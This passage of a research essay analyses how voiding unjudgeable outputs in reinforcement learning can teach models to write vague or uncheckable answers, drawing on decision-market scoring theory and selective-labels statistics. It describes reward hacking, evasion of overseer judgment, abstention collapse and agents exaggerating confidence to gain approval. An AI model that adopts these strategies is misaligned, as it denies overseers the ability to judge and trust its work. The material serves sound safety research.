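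Scaling matters more when there are three possible scores. Suppose one output in a group of G is an answer and the rest are abstentions that score zero. Che and colleagues show that, after scaling, the answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. In a group of eight, that is about ±2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The effective threshold for answering moves to 50%, so under a penalty of 4.5, training encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the scoring rule was meant to discourage. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided this by training without scaling. They calculate that scaling would have moved the threshold on one of their models to the point where a successful attempt and an uncheckable verdict earn the same reward.

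### What the model must be able to do

The argument holds only if the model's writing affects whether the overseer can judge it. If that depends only on the task, ∇p is zero and the baseline has no effect.

Voiding must also remove failures at a higher rate than successes, because voiding answers at random leaves q unchanged. To gain from voiding, the model needs some internal signal that an answer is likely to be wrong.

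Models have some ability to predict whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline paid tasks, half of which each model could solve. They gained one dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. After a few failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they declined more tasks and only slightly because they judged the tasks better. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, newer models still overestimated their success rates, by 13 to 41 percentage points depending on the model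 and the benchmark.

Overconfidence offers limited protection against this. An overconfident model that decided for itself when to be vague would do so too rarely, but training can find the dividing line by trial and error. This can work even if all the model's stated percentages are too high, as long as some feature of its internal state is more common before failures than before successes.

What a model must recognise to benefit from voiding depends on the baseline. Some trainers use one baseline for a whole batch of prompts. Suppose it is 0.5, and the model's resolved answers average 0.2 on a hard prompt and 0.8 on an easy one. The factor q − b is then −0.3 on the hard prompt and +0.3 on the easy one. Training therefore lowers the resolution rate on the hard prompt and raises it on the easy one, so a model can benefit just by recognising that a prompt is hard. GRPO uses a separate baseline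 for each prompt. If voids are left out of that baseline, q − b averages zero on both prompts, and there is no general pressure to avoid judgment on hard ones. GRPO still compares attempts at the same prompt, so to benefit, the model needs evidence that this particular attempt is going badly.

Such evidence might appear during the work, as when a proof reaches a step that the model cannot justify. Barkan and colleagues looked for something similar by asking ten models to estimate their chances of success after every action on long software tasks. Only four predicted success significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. But a model may have usable evidence that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Before one model underwent reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier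 to tell from its internal activity which of two verdicts was true. Training then led the model to give the uncheckable verdict almost everywhere, but its internal activity still distinguished true cases from false ones, with the classifier ranking a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

### When the pressure spreads beyond failures

A model that cannot reliably separate the tasks it will fail from those it will pass may avoid being judged on both. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong. The penalty for wrong answers was large enough that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in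 all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties on hard questions had caused it to abstain on easy ones too.

Trainers often add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, but that term failed here. The effects of the reward and the added term both carry the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 when a is 0.5 to about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so both effects weaken together. A model with 7 billion parameters recovered in a single run, but only after roughly 6,000 steps. The experiment also made collapse unusually likely, because the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token.

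*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of outputs contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score 0, so abstaining always scores higher than answering in these groups. Learning stops once every output in a group is an abstention.

In GRPO, dropping voids avoids this problem if the baseline also excludes them. In a group with two wrong answers and two voids, both wrong answers then equal the baseline, so the group produces no update. Using a single baseline for the whole batch brings the problem back, because wrong answers on hard prompts fall below it while voids do not. The model can then learn to produce voids on hard prompts, and that habit can carry over to prompts it handles well.

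### Finding the trick without intending to

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. Davis and Recht argue that training cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers. The same limit applies to evasive answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model can take to find an exploit. They gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words, and trained a model on the judge's scores in eight settings. In six, the model began exploiting the bias between step 68 and step 478. It started later where the rewarded feature was less closely associated with good answers in early training. No exploitation appeared in the other two settings, which the researchers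 attribute to how rare the rewarded behaviour was.

The training method also matters. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), the same starting model exploited its scoring to very different degrees under different training recipes, so a run without exploitation under one recipe is weak evidence about another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied how models discover exploits without further training, by letting them play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. Models often needed several games to find a hidden copy of the solution, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again.

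A model can usually stumble on an unjudgeable answer more easily than on a hidden file. Many responses in He and colleagues' run hit the length limit from the start, and vague conclusions are common in ordinary writing. Training would be less likely to reinforce more elaborate evasions, such as an argument that depends on a source the overseer cannot obtain, because a model would rarely produce them by chance.

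Voiding can teach a model to leave failures unresolved even if the model doesn't want to avoid scrutiny or know that an overseer exists. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as giving more influence to the internal computations that led to high-scoring actions. Suppose that when an argument runs into trouble, a model sometimes states a definite conclusion, which is usually wrong, and sometimes makes a general remark about the topic. The overseer marks the definite conclusions wrong and voids the remarks. Training weakens the first habit and doesn't change the second, so the model makes general remarks in a growing share of difficult cases. Because the scoring causes this shift, a monitor that searched the model's reasoning for a plan to evade judgment might find nothing.

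## The case from decision markets: advice that decides what gets scored

Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of this problem among paid forecasters. A company asks an expert how each of two plans would turn out, carries out the plan that looks better, and pays the expert according to how accurate the forecast for that plan was. Nobody learns how the other plan would have gone, so the company voids that forecast. The expert's advice therefore affects which forecast gets scored, much as a model's wording affects whether an overseer can judge its answer. Researchers have worked out when this arrangement rewards misleading advice and what a company must give up to prevent it.

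### Paying for an honest forecast

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay. If every other report earns strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster reports a probability r that an event will happen, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, one version of the score is

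1 − (o − r)²

A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to score, on average,

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals q. Someone who believes that rain has an 80% chance expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 80%, 0.80 from reporting 100% and 0.75 from reporting 50%.

The middle term, q(1 − q), is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence which event is scored. It is largest when q is 0.5, so an honest forecaster averages 0.75 on a coin toss and 1 on an event that is certain. A forecaster who could choose the event would therefore choose a predictable one.

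A prediction market applies the same idea to many forecasters. In a version that the economist Robin Hanson designed, traders take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader who repeats the existing forecast earns nothing, so the sponsor avoids paying twice for the same information, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves the forecast from r₀ to the true probability q earns (r₀ − q)² on average.

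Hanson also proposed decision markets, which use such forecasts to choose an action. The decision maker, called the principal, opens a market for each possible action to forecast what would happen if they took it. When trading ends, the principal takes the action with the best forecast and voids the other markets. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers and prefers the one more likely to finish on time.

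### A lie that pays

Suppose the market gives developer A an 80% chance of finishing on time and developer B a 70% chance. One trader knows that A's figure is right but B's chance is really 10%.

If the trader reports honestly, the forecasts become 0.80 for A and 0.10 for B, and the manager hires A. The trader did not change A's forecast and earns 0 on it. The trader's correction to B's forecast was large and useful, but the trader earns 0 on that too because the manager voids B's market.

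Now suppose the trader reports 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. The manager hires B, and the trader earns (0.70 − 0.10)² = 0.36 on average for correcting the forecast for B. The trader loses nothing on the false report about A because the manager voids that market. The project now has a 10% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%. The trader can profit from knowing that B is a poor choice only if the manager hires B.

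The lie is safe only if nobody corrects it before trading ends. If another trader moves A back to 0.80, the manager hires A and the liar loses (0.80 − 0.05)², or about 0.56, on average. At these prices, the liar profits on average if the lie has more than about a 61% chance of going uncorrected. The trader who corrects it gains the same 0.56, so competition offers some protection, but only if someone else knows the truth about A and has time to act.

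A trader with good news can face the same temptation. In Chen and colleagues' example, the market gives A 60% and B 80%, and a trader knows that A's chance is 70%. If the trader reports honestly, B stays ahead and the trader earns nothing. By also pushing B's forecast below 70%, the trader gets A hired and earns a small profit from the accurate forecast for A.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

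Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that a broad class of scoring formulas cannot solve this problem. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, restates the theorem with its conditions. A single expert gives a probability for every outcome under each of a finite number of actions. The principal follows the "max" rule, always taking the action whose forecast looks best. The scoring rule is symmetric, so swapping the labels of the outcomes would not change the expert's pay.

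Under these conditions, no scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper. A quasi-strictly proper rule would lead the expert to report honestly on the best action, so that the principal takes it, and would give the expert no reason to lie about the other actions.

The reason can be shown with two outcomes, success and failure. To reward honesty about the action taken, the score must be strictly proper for that forecast. Let G(q) be the average score of an honest expert when the chance of success is q. Strict properness makes G strictly convex, and symmetry makes G(q) equal to G(1 − q), so G is lowest at q = 0.5. If action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time, the principal wants action 1, but G(0.25) is higher than G(0.5). The expert therefore scores higher on average by reporting, for example, 0.20 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2, so that the principal chooses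 action 2.

Under the quadratic score above, the lie raises the expert's average from 0.75 to about 0.81. Othman and Sandholm used the same two actions with a logarithmic score, where the average rises from about −0.69 to −0.56. The expert in this proof gains simply because action 2 is easier to predict, and has no rivals and no earlier forecast to correct.

Symmetry matters to the result. Othman and Sandholm also showed that a principal who pays more for success than for failure can induce a single expert to reveal the best action. But the payment formula must then include the principal's preferences over outcomes, which Hudson notes can be very hard to specify. Unequal payments also don't solve the problem for a decision market that uses the max rule, since Othman and Sandholm found that no scoring rule makes honest trading optimal there.

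Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility to every market in which some action may have no chance of being taken. Suppose an action has zero probability under the final forecasts, and two traders disagree only about that action. The principal will never observe an outcome that bears on their disagreement, so a payment that depends on observed outcomes can't make both traders strictly prefer reporting honestly.

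### Giving every action a chance

In the repair that follows from Chen and colleagues' proof, the principal commits to a lottery in which every action has some chance of being selected, a condition called full support, and then divides each score by the selected action's chance. If that chance is d, the trader receives the score with probability d and the score is multiplied by 1/d, so d cancels out of the average. The trader therefore expects the same pay as in separate prediction markets that all pay out, and has nothing to gain from influencing the choice.

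In the hiring example, suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest trader leaves A ahead, so the manager has a 5% chance of hiring B. If that happens, the payment for correcting B's forecast is 20 times larger, so it averages 0.05 × 20 × 0.36 = 0.36. A trader who lies about A also averages 0.36 on B, but now loses about 0.56 on average for the false report, because A still has a 5% chance of being hired and any loss on A is also 20 times larger.

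| Rule | Honest trader's average pay | Liar's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favourite, void the other market | 0 | 0.36 |
| Hire the other developer 5% of the time, divide scores by the chance | 0.36 | −0.20 |

Actual payments vary widely around these averages. In 95% of cases, the manager hires A and the honest trader receives nothing. In the other 5%, the trader receives 9.6 if B finishes late and pays 14.4 if B finishes on time. These amounts are 0.48 and 0.72 multiplied by 20. If B's chance of being hired were 1%, the multiplier would be 100, and as that chance approaches zero, the principal's possible loss grows without limit.

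Chen and colleagues also show how to fit the lottery to a budget. The principal divides the most that an action's market could cost before scaling by the budget to get the smallest chance they can afford to give that action. Here the most the manager could owe on B before scaling is 0.48, so a budget of 9.6 allows a chance as low as 5%, while a budget of 2.4 requires at least 20%. The favourite gets the remaining probability.

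The lottery also leads to some bad hires. With honest forecasts, the project finishes on time 76.5% of the time under the 5% lottery and 80% of the time if the manager always hires A. That loss may be worth accepting for information that could prevent a much worse choice, but the manager has to risk hiring B after learning that B is unsuitable. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would keep a promise to follow the lottery. If traders doubt it too, the incentive to be honest weakens. Hudson adds that some actions are too harmful to take even rarely, and that in machine learning very small chances require very large amounts of training data.

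Wang and Pfeiffer replace the score with contracts that traders buy in advance. If B had a 5% chance of being hired, a contract on B pays $20 when the manager hires B and the predicted outcome occurs. If the manager hires A, the contract is worthless and the trader gets no refund, so even a market doesn't have to void bets on the action not taken. On average, a trader earns the same as under Chen and colleagues' rule. The purchase price covers the trader's worst loss, so nobody has to pursue traders for debts.

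*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), by the same two researchers, proposes a way to avoid the lottery. The principal holds a private clue about how well one of the actions would work. Experts forecast what the clue shows, and the principal scores them against it whichever action she takes, so she can always take the best one. In simulations with clues that were right two thirds of the time, agents trained this way performed about as well as a calculation with access to everyone's information. The method requires a clue that is independent of the experts' own and that nobody can manipulate.

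### What a single adviser can be paid to reveal

A principal with one adviser might ask the adviser to recommend an action and forecast its results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much of this information she can pay the adviser to report honestly if she always follows the recommendation. They assume that she wants to maximise her average utility, a numerical measure of how much she values an outcome.

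Their answer is that payment can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about its expected utility, but about no other feature of its results. Strictly rewarding an honest report of how variable the results are, for example, or how likely one particular outcome is, would give the adviser a reason to recommend the wrong action, because the adviser could earn more by choosing an action whose results are easier to predict. In their example, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so with ten outcomes the adviser would earn ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

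The payments that do work amount to selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. Suppose the adviser states an expected utility of m, receives m shares, and pays m²/2 for them. Each share pays 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 otherwise. An adviser who recommends developer A and honestly reports 0.80 expects to earn 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.32. Exaggerating to 1.00 would reduce this to 0.30, and recommending B and honestly reporting 0.10 would earn only 0.005. The adviser gains when the project succeeds, so has no reason to recommend a developer who will predictably fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a principal with several advisers must not let any of them profit when the project goes badly, as a short seller would.

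The drawback is that the principal learns less, because the adviser earns nothing for revealing that B's chance is 10%. She can recover some of the missing detail by using two advisers. One holds shares and recommends an action, while the other has no say in the choice and forecasts the results under a proper scoring rule. This works even if the two advisers have different information. The shares still have to pay according to outcomes that the principal can observe and value, which an overseer cannot do if she cannot judge the answer.

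### Making experts compete

In Hudson's proposal, two experts forecast the outcome of every action the principal could take. The principal takes one, observes the outcome, and pays each expert the score of their own forecast for that action minus the score of the other expert's. The payments add up to zero. The principal doesn't need to build her preferences into the payment or choose at random.

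An action with a predictable outcome no longer helps either expert, because it raises both scores equally. An expert can gain only by predicting the outcome of the action the principal takes more accurately than the rival does.

Hudson combines these payments with an "optimistic" decision rule, under which the principal considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If one expert reports 0.05 for developer A and the other truthfully reports 0.80, the manager believes 0.80 and hires A. The liar loses about 0.56 on average to the honest expert. If one expert instead reports 0.95 for B and the other truthfully reports 0.10, the manager hires B, and the exaggerator loses about 0.72 on average. The manager is worse off for hiring B, but an expert who expects an honest rival would not exaggerate in this way.

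The theorem is about equilibria, which are sets of reports where no expert could gain by changing only their own. If both experts know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes her preferred action and both experts report honestly on it. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, but usually no strict reason to tell the truth about them either. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with this property must use zero-sum payments, so ordinary accuracy scores would not produce it.

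Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training included the effect of the forecasts on the principal's choice. A network trained alone became more accurate about the action the principal took but less accurate across all the actions, and the principal's gains levelled off. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal's gains kept rising. Zero-sum training with two different forecasts from the same network also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it, and it worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

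The theorem assumes that both experts know the same things, which is restrictive. This assumption is more plausible when both are copies of one AI model, and Hudson's networks still behaved well when random variation made their forecasts differ.

Even honest experts can mislead a principal by leaving something out. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), the principal wants the shortest description of possible outcomes that contains everything relevant to her decision. The paper proves that no scoring rule can in general make a single agent give her that description. Sometimes a minimal description is enough, so the rule must give it the top score. The agent can then offer a minimal description in every case, and the principal can't see what is missing. A solution is to use two agents. The first proposes a description, and the second earns a large reward, taken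 from the first, for adding a detail that changes the decision.

Hudson and colleagues applied this to a case where one language model chooses tests to help a weaker one, the judge, decide which of two programs is better. When asked only for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. Instructions to act as if these rewards applied led to fewer tests and more accurate decisions than ordinary requests for short, relevant lists. The researchers also trained eight open models on a version of the rewards. Six used fewer tests after training, and accuracy fell significantly in only one. The judge's competence still limits the method, because a detail counts as relevant only if it changes the judge's mind.

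### The dispute over futarchy

Decision markets can also mislead when every trader is honest. This possibility is central to a dispute over futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets choose the policies.

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued, with a theorem, that markets with cancelled bets estimate what tends to happen in cases where the principal takes an action (a conditional estimate), not what the action would cause (a causal estimate). The principal needs a causal estimate to decide whether to act.

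Suppose a company's board launches a product only when it privately expects a good economy, and that good and bad economies are equally likely. In a good economy, profit would be 90 with the launch and 100 without it. In a bad one, it would be 30 with the launch and 40 without it. The launch lowers profit by 10 either way. But bets on profit with the launch count only in a good economy, so honest traders price it at 90. Bets on profit without the launch count only in a bad economy, so traders price it at 40. Anyone who reads the difference as the effect of the launch will think the launch adds 50.

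Letting the market make the decision removes the board's private judgment, but prices can still mislead if news arrives during trading. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success, while project B's chance is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. A public test will reveal B's chance before trading ends. Traders expect the principal to choose B only if the test goes well, so bets on B count only when its chance is 90%. Before the test, B's price is therefore about 0.90, although its average chance is 55%. The final price will be right, but a principal who acted on the early price would choose B when A was more likely to succeed.

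Hanson replied that the flaw is minor and fixable, and these examples support part of that reply. The gap disappears if the prices already reflect everything that influences the principal's choice when the principal makes it. It also disappears with Chen and colleagues' lottery. Suppose the board launches 95% of the time in good economies and 5% of the time in bad ones, and the market divides each payment by the chance the board had of making the choice it made. The forecasts are then 60 with the launch and 70 without it, which gives the correct loss of 10.

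But these are changes to the basic design, and the lottery has the drawbacks described above. A market that simply refunds bets on the action not taken gives conditional estimates, as Dynomight claimed. How far those estimates mislead depends on how much the decision-maker knows that the traders do not. Rasmont has published a further critique of futarchy since Hanson's reply.

### How far the analogy reaches

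These results can be applied to AI training by treating a judged output as a bet on the action the principal takes, and an unscored one as a bet on an action she doesn't take. A trader's pay is the new forecast's score minus the old one's, so a cancelled bet and a repeat of the old forecast both earn zero. Likewise, as the previous section showed, dropping an output from training has the same average effect as giving it the baseline score.

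The match is closest when a model gives advice and the overseer checks only the advice that someone follows. For example, a model might recommend one of two experiments and predict the results of both. If the laboratory runs the recommended experiment and scores only that prediction, Othman and Sandholm's theorem applies almost unchanged. A quadratic score then rewards the model for recommending experiments with predictable results. As with vague answers, reinforcement learning can lead the model to this strategy without deliberate planning. Training on a fixed set of past results doesn't create the same direct pressure, because the recommendation can't change those results, although Hudson lists other ways manipulation could arise.

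Suppose a different trader has mistakenly raised A's forecast from 0.80 to 0.95 and then discovers the error. The expected loss is (0.95 − 0.80)², or about 0.02, but only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore wants the manager to hire B, whatever B's merits, because that would void the bet. A model has the same incentive to write a vague answer when its answer will probably score below the baseline and a vaguer ending would prevent the overseer from judging it.

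The analogy is weaker when the overseer scores work instead of forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest report of a belief, and the impossibility theorems concern beliefs that a principal cannot elicit through payments. A summary of a research paper isn't a probability, and nobody needs the model's beliefs about the summaries it did not write. So the theorems don't prove that voiding must corrupt summaries. The incentive to influence what gets scored does carry over, but it follows from the arithmetic of training without any theorem about markets.

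In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) argues that paid advice should influence the decision but not the answer key the principal uses to score it. Any remaining influence is measured by ε, the most that an adviser's own report can shift the probability of any set of verdicts away from a reference that ignores the report. If L bounds how strongly the payment depends on the verdict, honest advice can lose at most 2Lε of its advantage over dishonest advice. For payments between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, that is at most 0.10. A forecast can meet this standard because an outside event supplies the answer. But an overseer has to read a summary to grade it, so its wording inevitably affects the verdict, including whether there is one.

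Chen and colleagues' lottery only partly carries over to overseeing an AI. A manager can choose to give developer B a 5% chance, but an overseer can't choose how likely they are to understand a proof. If a more thorough check could settle whether an output is right, auditing at random would give every output a known chance of being judged. If no available check could settle it, that chance is zero, so there is no score to scale up.

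Making outputs compete does not necessarily help either. GRPO resembles Hudson's scheme in scoring each output against others for the same prompt, but it lacks one of the scheme's protections. Hudson's two experts forecast the same action, so the principal scores both forecasts or neither. In GRPO, one output can be void while the others are scored, so a weak answer may never be compared with the better ones. To copy the protection, a trainer would have to judge competing outputs on a shared question that neither output could make void.

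A model may also gain from the decision itself. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that report their confidence before acting and need approval to proceed. Every report receives a score, but approval brings its own reward. An agent that has a 70% chance of success but needs to report 90% to get approval loses only (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.04 on the quadratic score by exaggerating. If approval is worth more than that, the agent does better by exaggerating. Experiments with three families of open models supported their predictions. Chen and colleagues assume that experts do not care which action the principal takes, and Lovén and colleagues point out that the lottery cannot be used as a fix when experts do care. Scoring every case would therefore not be enough to make such an agent honest.

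If the model cannot affect whether a case can be judged, most of the analogy no longer applies. A market that the sponsor cancels whenever it rains still rewards honest forecasts, because no trader controls the weather. But conditional estimates can still differ from causal ones, so the data can mislead even when no one games the rules. For example, the resolved score q can misstate how well a model summarises papers in a branch of mathematics that its overseer doesn't know, even if the model can't game which cases are voided.

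## The case that selective labels mislead the reward model

A reward model learns only from the cases that overseers resolved, but it scores every output. Void cases can therefore mislead it even if the model in training has no influence over which cases go void. If the resolved outputs of some kind are better or worse than the void ones, the reward model learns the wrong score for that kind, and its training data contain no sign of the error. Much of the early work on this problem was about courts, where a judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe.

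### Bail and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A program that predicts who will reoffend might help, and courts have plenty of past cases to train it on. But the records show reoffending only for defendants whom a judge released, since nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done at home. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues returned to it in 2018 with bail decisions from New York City.

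The missing outcomes for jailed defendants matter more when judges use information that isn't in the program's data. Suppose the records list age and previous arrests, but a judge also notices whether the defendant's family came to court. Among young defendants with many arrests, the judge releases mainly those with family support, and few of them reoffend. A program trained only on the released defendants will rate all young defendants with many arrests as safe, including those the judge had good reason to jail.

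Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and 12 of those 70 reoffend. To test the program at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the program rates riskiest, and counts the reoffenders among the remaining 70. If there are only 8, the program has outperformed the strict judge.

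The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that the two groups of 100 are alike. It also needs judges who differ in leniency. It can't test the program at a release rate above the most lenient judge's, because no one knows how the ten defendants that judge jailed would have behaved if released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) notes that evaluators still face this problem whenever their data come from the decision system they hope to improve. He describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that give the existing rules of thumb a firmer statistical basis.

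An overseer who voids some outputs is like the judge, because the overseer's decision determines which outputs get labels. A trainer could copy contraction by randomly assigning outputs to overseers who void at different rates. The analogy is imperfect because the court learns what defendants really did when a lenient judge releases more of them, while an overseer who voids fewer outputs may just be guessing more. The extra labels help only if that overseer can judge the extra cases.

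*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores another remedy, which is to fill in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the program can treat that kind as risky. This doesn't work well for voids, because overseers who all void a certain kind of proof agree only that they can't judge it, which gives the trainer no label to fill in.

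### Why the label is missing

The harm from missing labels depends on why they are missing. For any output, let x be what the trainer can see, such as its topic and length, and let y be whether the output is sound.

If chance alone decides which outputs the overseers resolve, the data are missing completely at random, and the trainer simply has fewer labels. The resolution rate may instead depend on x, but not on y among outputs with the same x. Statisticians confusingly call this missing at random. For example, overseers short of time might resolve half of the short answers and a tenth of the long ones, whatever their quality. Short answers would then be overrepresented among the labels, but the labelled long answers would still be representative of long answers in general.

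The harder case is when labels are missing not at random, meaning that the resolution rate depends on y even among outputs that look the same to the trainer. *Flexible Low-Rank Statistical Modeling with Side Information* (2013) gives the example of a film fan who rates only the films he especially likes or dislikes. A model may predict those ratings well and still do badly on the films he never rated. Customers with extreme experiences also leave more reviews than other customers. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), the observed ratings in such a case are generally not enough to determine what the average would be if everyone had responded.

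### A hundred hard answers

Suppose a model gives 100 hard answers that all look alike to the trainer, and 50 of them are sound. The overseers confirm 10 of the sound answers, catch 5 of the flawed ones and leave the other 85 unscored. Of the 15 labels, 10 are positive, so the share of sound answers estimated from the labels is 67%.

Suppose a different group of overseers is good at finding mistakes but reluctant to vouch for anything. They confirm 5 sound answers, catch 20 flawed ones and leave 75 unscored. Sound answers make up 5 of their 25 labels, or 20%. Every label from both groups is correct, but the true share of sound answers is 50% in both cases.

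The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of soundness among resolved cases = true odds × (share of sound answers confirmed ÷ share of flawed answers caught)

Here the true odds of sound to flawed answers are 1 to 1. The first group confirms 20% of the sound answers and catches 10% of the flawed ones, so its labels show odds of 2 to 1. The second group confirms 10% and catches 40%, so its labels show odds of 1 to 4. The labeled odds match the true odds only if overseers resolve sound and flawed answers at the same rate.

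Selective labels can make work look worse or better than it is, depending on the kind of work. Overseers can prove that a program has a bug more easily than that it has none, so they will tend to score buggy programs more often than correct ones, and hard programs will look worse than they are. Long arguments may look better than they are, because those with a subtle gap tend to go unscored, especially if the sound ones end in results that are easy to check. Answers may also look better than they are if a model tends to be vague when it is wrong, since its wrong answers are then harder to score.

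Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. With 10,000 answers, the first group would produce 1,500 labels and a precise estimate of 67%. If the trainer assumes nothing about the voids, the first group's original labels are compatible with any true share from 10% to 95%, and the second group's with any share from 5% to 80%.

A second measurement can sometimes narrow the range. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and doesn't always see the reward, in some cases because of the reward's own value. The learner also sees a clue related to the reward. It can still recover the average reward if the clue carries enough information about the reward and, among cases with the same reward, is unrelated to whether the reward is missing.

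Suppose the clue in the first example is that a separate model reaches the same conclusion. This happens for 8 of the 10 sound answers that the overseers confirmed, for 2 of the 5 flawed answers they caught, and for 50 of the 85 voids. If n of the voids are sound, then

0.8n + 0.4(85 − n) = 50

so n is 40. Adding the 10 confirmed answers gives 50 sound answers out of 100, which is the truth. The method fails if overseers more readily confirm an answer that the other model also reached. The clue is then more common among the sound answers they confirmed than among the sound answers they voided, and the figure of 0.8 is wrong for the voids. The trainer can't check this without knowing which voids are sound.

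### How training finds the overrated answers

Selective labels do damage when the ratio in the formula differs between kinds of answer. If the reward model's score is the logarithm of the odds that an answer is sound, the error it learns is the logarithm of that ratio. A ratio that is the same for every kind of answer shifts every score by the same amount, which does little damage. The reward model still ranks answers correctly, and GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's average.

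Suppose a model can answer hard questions in a plain style or an elaborate one. Plain answers are sound 60% of the time, and overseers resolve 30% of both the sound and the unsound ones, so the labels correctly show that 60% are sound. Elaborate answers are like those in the first example, where 50% are sound but the labels show 67%. The reward model therefore gives the elaborate style higher scores. If the model switches completely from plain to elaborate answers, its predicted accuracy rises from 60% to 67% while its true accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

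Small errors of this kind can have large effects, even with the standard penalty that pulls a model back toward its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the model with the best score after the penalty gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the labels, the odds are 2 to 1 for elaborate answers and 1.5 to 1 for plain ones, so the elaborate style is ahead by a factor of 4/3. When β is 0.1, training raises that factor to the tenth power, which is about 18. A model that first used the two styles equally often would end up using the elaborate one about 95% of the time.

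Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a similar sequence for a different bias. They hypothesise, without data of their own, that stress may change what paid raters prefer. They argue that independent errors centred on a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains, enters the reward model and can grow during training. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found that training against an imperfect reward model can make true performance worse. Selective labels produce a persistent shift. Labelling the model's new outputs after training would not remove it, because overseers would still confirm sound elaborate answers at twice the rate they catch flawed ones.

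### Weighting each label by its chance

Where the reason for a missing label is visible, the trainer can correct for it. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each label 1/e times, where e is the chance that an output of that kind gets a label. (The lottery payments in decision markets use the same principle.)

Suppose a model writes 100 short answers, of which 80 are sound, and 100 long ones, of which 40 are sound, so 60% are sound overall. The overseers score half of the short answers and a tenth of the long ones, regardless of quality. They find 40 of 50 short answers sound and 4 of 10 long ones, so 44 of the 60 scored answers are sound, or 73%. Counting each scored short answer twice and each scored long answer ten times gives 80 + 40 = 120 sound answers out of 200, which is the correct 60%.

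Weighting cannot correct for a type of answer that has no chance of being scored. If the overseers resolve no long answers, there are no labels for long answers to multiply, and the estimate of 80% applies only to short ones. The reward model may still extrapolate well from short answers to long ones, as research on easy-to-hard generalisation suggests, but weighting does not help it do so.

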